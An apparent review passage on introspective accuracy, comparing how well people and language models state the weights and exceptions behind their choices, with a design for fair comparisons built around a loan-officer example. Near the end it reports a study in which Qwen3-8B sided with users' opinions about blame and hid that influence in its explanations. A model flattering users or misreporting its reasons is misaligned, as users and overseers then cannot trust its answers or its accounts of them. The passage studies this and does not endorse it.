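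In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or pairs of films. Each option had nine attributes, such as size or kitchen quality. People then reported how much each attribute had mattered and which of three common shortcuts they had used, such as relying on one attribute. The average correlation between their reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had expected about 0.44 for the homes. Paid observers who saw all of a person's choices inferred the weights less accurately than that person did.

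People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly described their use of all three shortcuts, compared with 17% expected from guessing. An exception is also a claim about how considerations combine, so these figures are probably a better guide to exceptions than the high correlations for weights, though nobody in these studies stated an "unless" clause.

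A mismatch between a stated and a fitted policy doesn't prove that the person lacks insight, because the statistical model or the way researchers asked for the description may be at fault (Rakow, 2014, *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*). Exceptions make this problem worse because researchers usually treat variation that the fitted policy can't explain as inconsistency (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021). In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, policies fitted to Irish general practitioners explained 78% of the variation in their judgments of how severe patients' back pain was, and 71% for the risk of future disability. If a doctor always makes the same exception and the model has no term for it, the exception becomes part of the unexplained variation and looks like inconsistency unless researchers repeat cases.

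Researchers have given language models a similar task. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of invented people with randomly assigned preferences. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews the results. The weights the models reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights fitted to their choices, and further training on accurate reports raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. That training may have taught the models facts about their preferences without enabling them to observe their own decisions, but the difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict what a model will do.

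### Comparing people and models fairly

We can't conclude from 0.80 for people and 0.54 for GPT-4o that people know their own policies better, because the test conditions differed. The people chose for themselves, knew from the start to notice how they were choosing, and could remember their choices when they described them. The models chose for invented characters and reported in separate sessions. A fair comparison of the exceptions that people and models state would keep six things the same.

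| Keep the same | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| Cases | Every speaker reads the same applications, as text and in the same order |
| Counterexamples seen | Every speaker starts with the same main clause and the same 40 past loans, including the same four defaults |
| Chance to revise | Every speaker may reword the rule once before the coder freezes it |
| Request | Every speaker gets the same instruction: "State the rule you use, with any exceptions" |
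| Length limit | Every rule has at most 50 words |
| Applier | One applier answers the questions for every rule, without knowing who wrote it |

A length limit does not necessarily put models at a disadvantage. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the Qwen 3 models' private reasoning averaged 722 words and their explanations averaged 135, yet observers predicted better from the explanations than from the reasoning.

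People and the model should also get the same number of attempts. A researcher who asks 50 officers for one rule each should ask the model in 50 fresh sessions, and should not pick the best of the 50 answers. In a pilot for *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026), two calls to a language model with identical input gave identical decisions on a set of test items, but the rules stated in those calls gave different decisions on 450 possible items. So a rule from a single session may misrepresent even a model that decides consistently.

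#### When the model can reread every case

Learners given the same cases may not have the same access to them later. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) adapted for language models an experiment in which people had learned the meaning of an invented word from coloured shapes. People had seen up to five shapes at a time, with feedback after each set. The models received the earlier shapes and their correct labels as one continuous text, so they could consult every earlier example, while people had to rely on memory.

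A model with old case files in its prompt can easily write an exception that only restates those cases. For example, it can combine Novak's exact income, job length and district. An officer who has forgotten Novak's income and address can't do this, and may instead say "unless the job is new", which at least predicts decisions in other cases. The model's exception would fit the old cases better, but the officer's might well predict new ones better.

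The coder can separate the speaker's ability from this difference in access by running the comparison twice. In the first version, the officer and the model can both reread the files while stating the rule. In the second, each writes 50 words of notes and then states the rule from the notes alone, with the model in a new session. If the model's exceptions predict better in the second version, access to the files was leading the model to restate what was in them.

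Another problem is that a model can work out its rule by reading earlier decisions in the prompt, much as an outside observer would. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) prevents this by collecting decisions and self-descriptions in separate sessions. The coder can't clear an officer's memory between sessions, but can do what Morris and colleagues did and show the officer's decisions to another person, to see how much of the rule that person can infer from the decisions alone.

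### Exceptions that appear because someone asked

Asking for exceptions implies that some exist, and a cooperative speaker will usually find one. Drucker and Mahowald's models kept producing counterexamples for much the same reason, since their instructions required one every round. The officer might mention the six-month clause because it sounds prudent, without ever having used it.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test. They gave models stories of personal conflicts in which the user had added an opinion about who was to blame, then selected answers that agreed with the user. In half of these cases, removing the opinion would have changed the answer, and in the other half it would have made little or no difference. Qwen3-8B almost never mentioned the opinion when asked to explain its answers. Training on explanations of unexpected behaviour taught it to cite the opinion as the cause,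 but not to recognise when this was true. The trained model cited the opinion in 84% of the cases where it had mattered and 82% of those where it hadn't.

The coder can estimate how many exceptions speakers state only because they were asked for them by asking a random half to "describe how you decide" and the other half to "describe how you decide, with any exceptions". If the second group states twice as many exceptions, and the extra ones don't help observers predict that group's decisions, the wording probably produced them. The coder can also have speakers apply a rule with no exceptions, such as approving everyone above 40,000, and then ask which exceptions they used, since any they report will be false.

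An exception can be faithful even if the officer has never used it. The officer may never have met an applicant under notice of dismissal, but would refuse one immediately. The coder can't tell from past decisions whether the officer holds this exception or made it up to satisfy the coder, so the coder has to write some applications from people under notice and see whether the officer refuses them.
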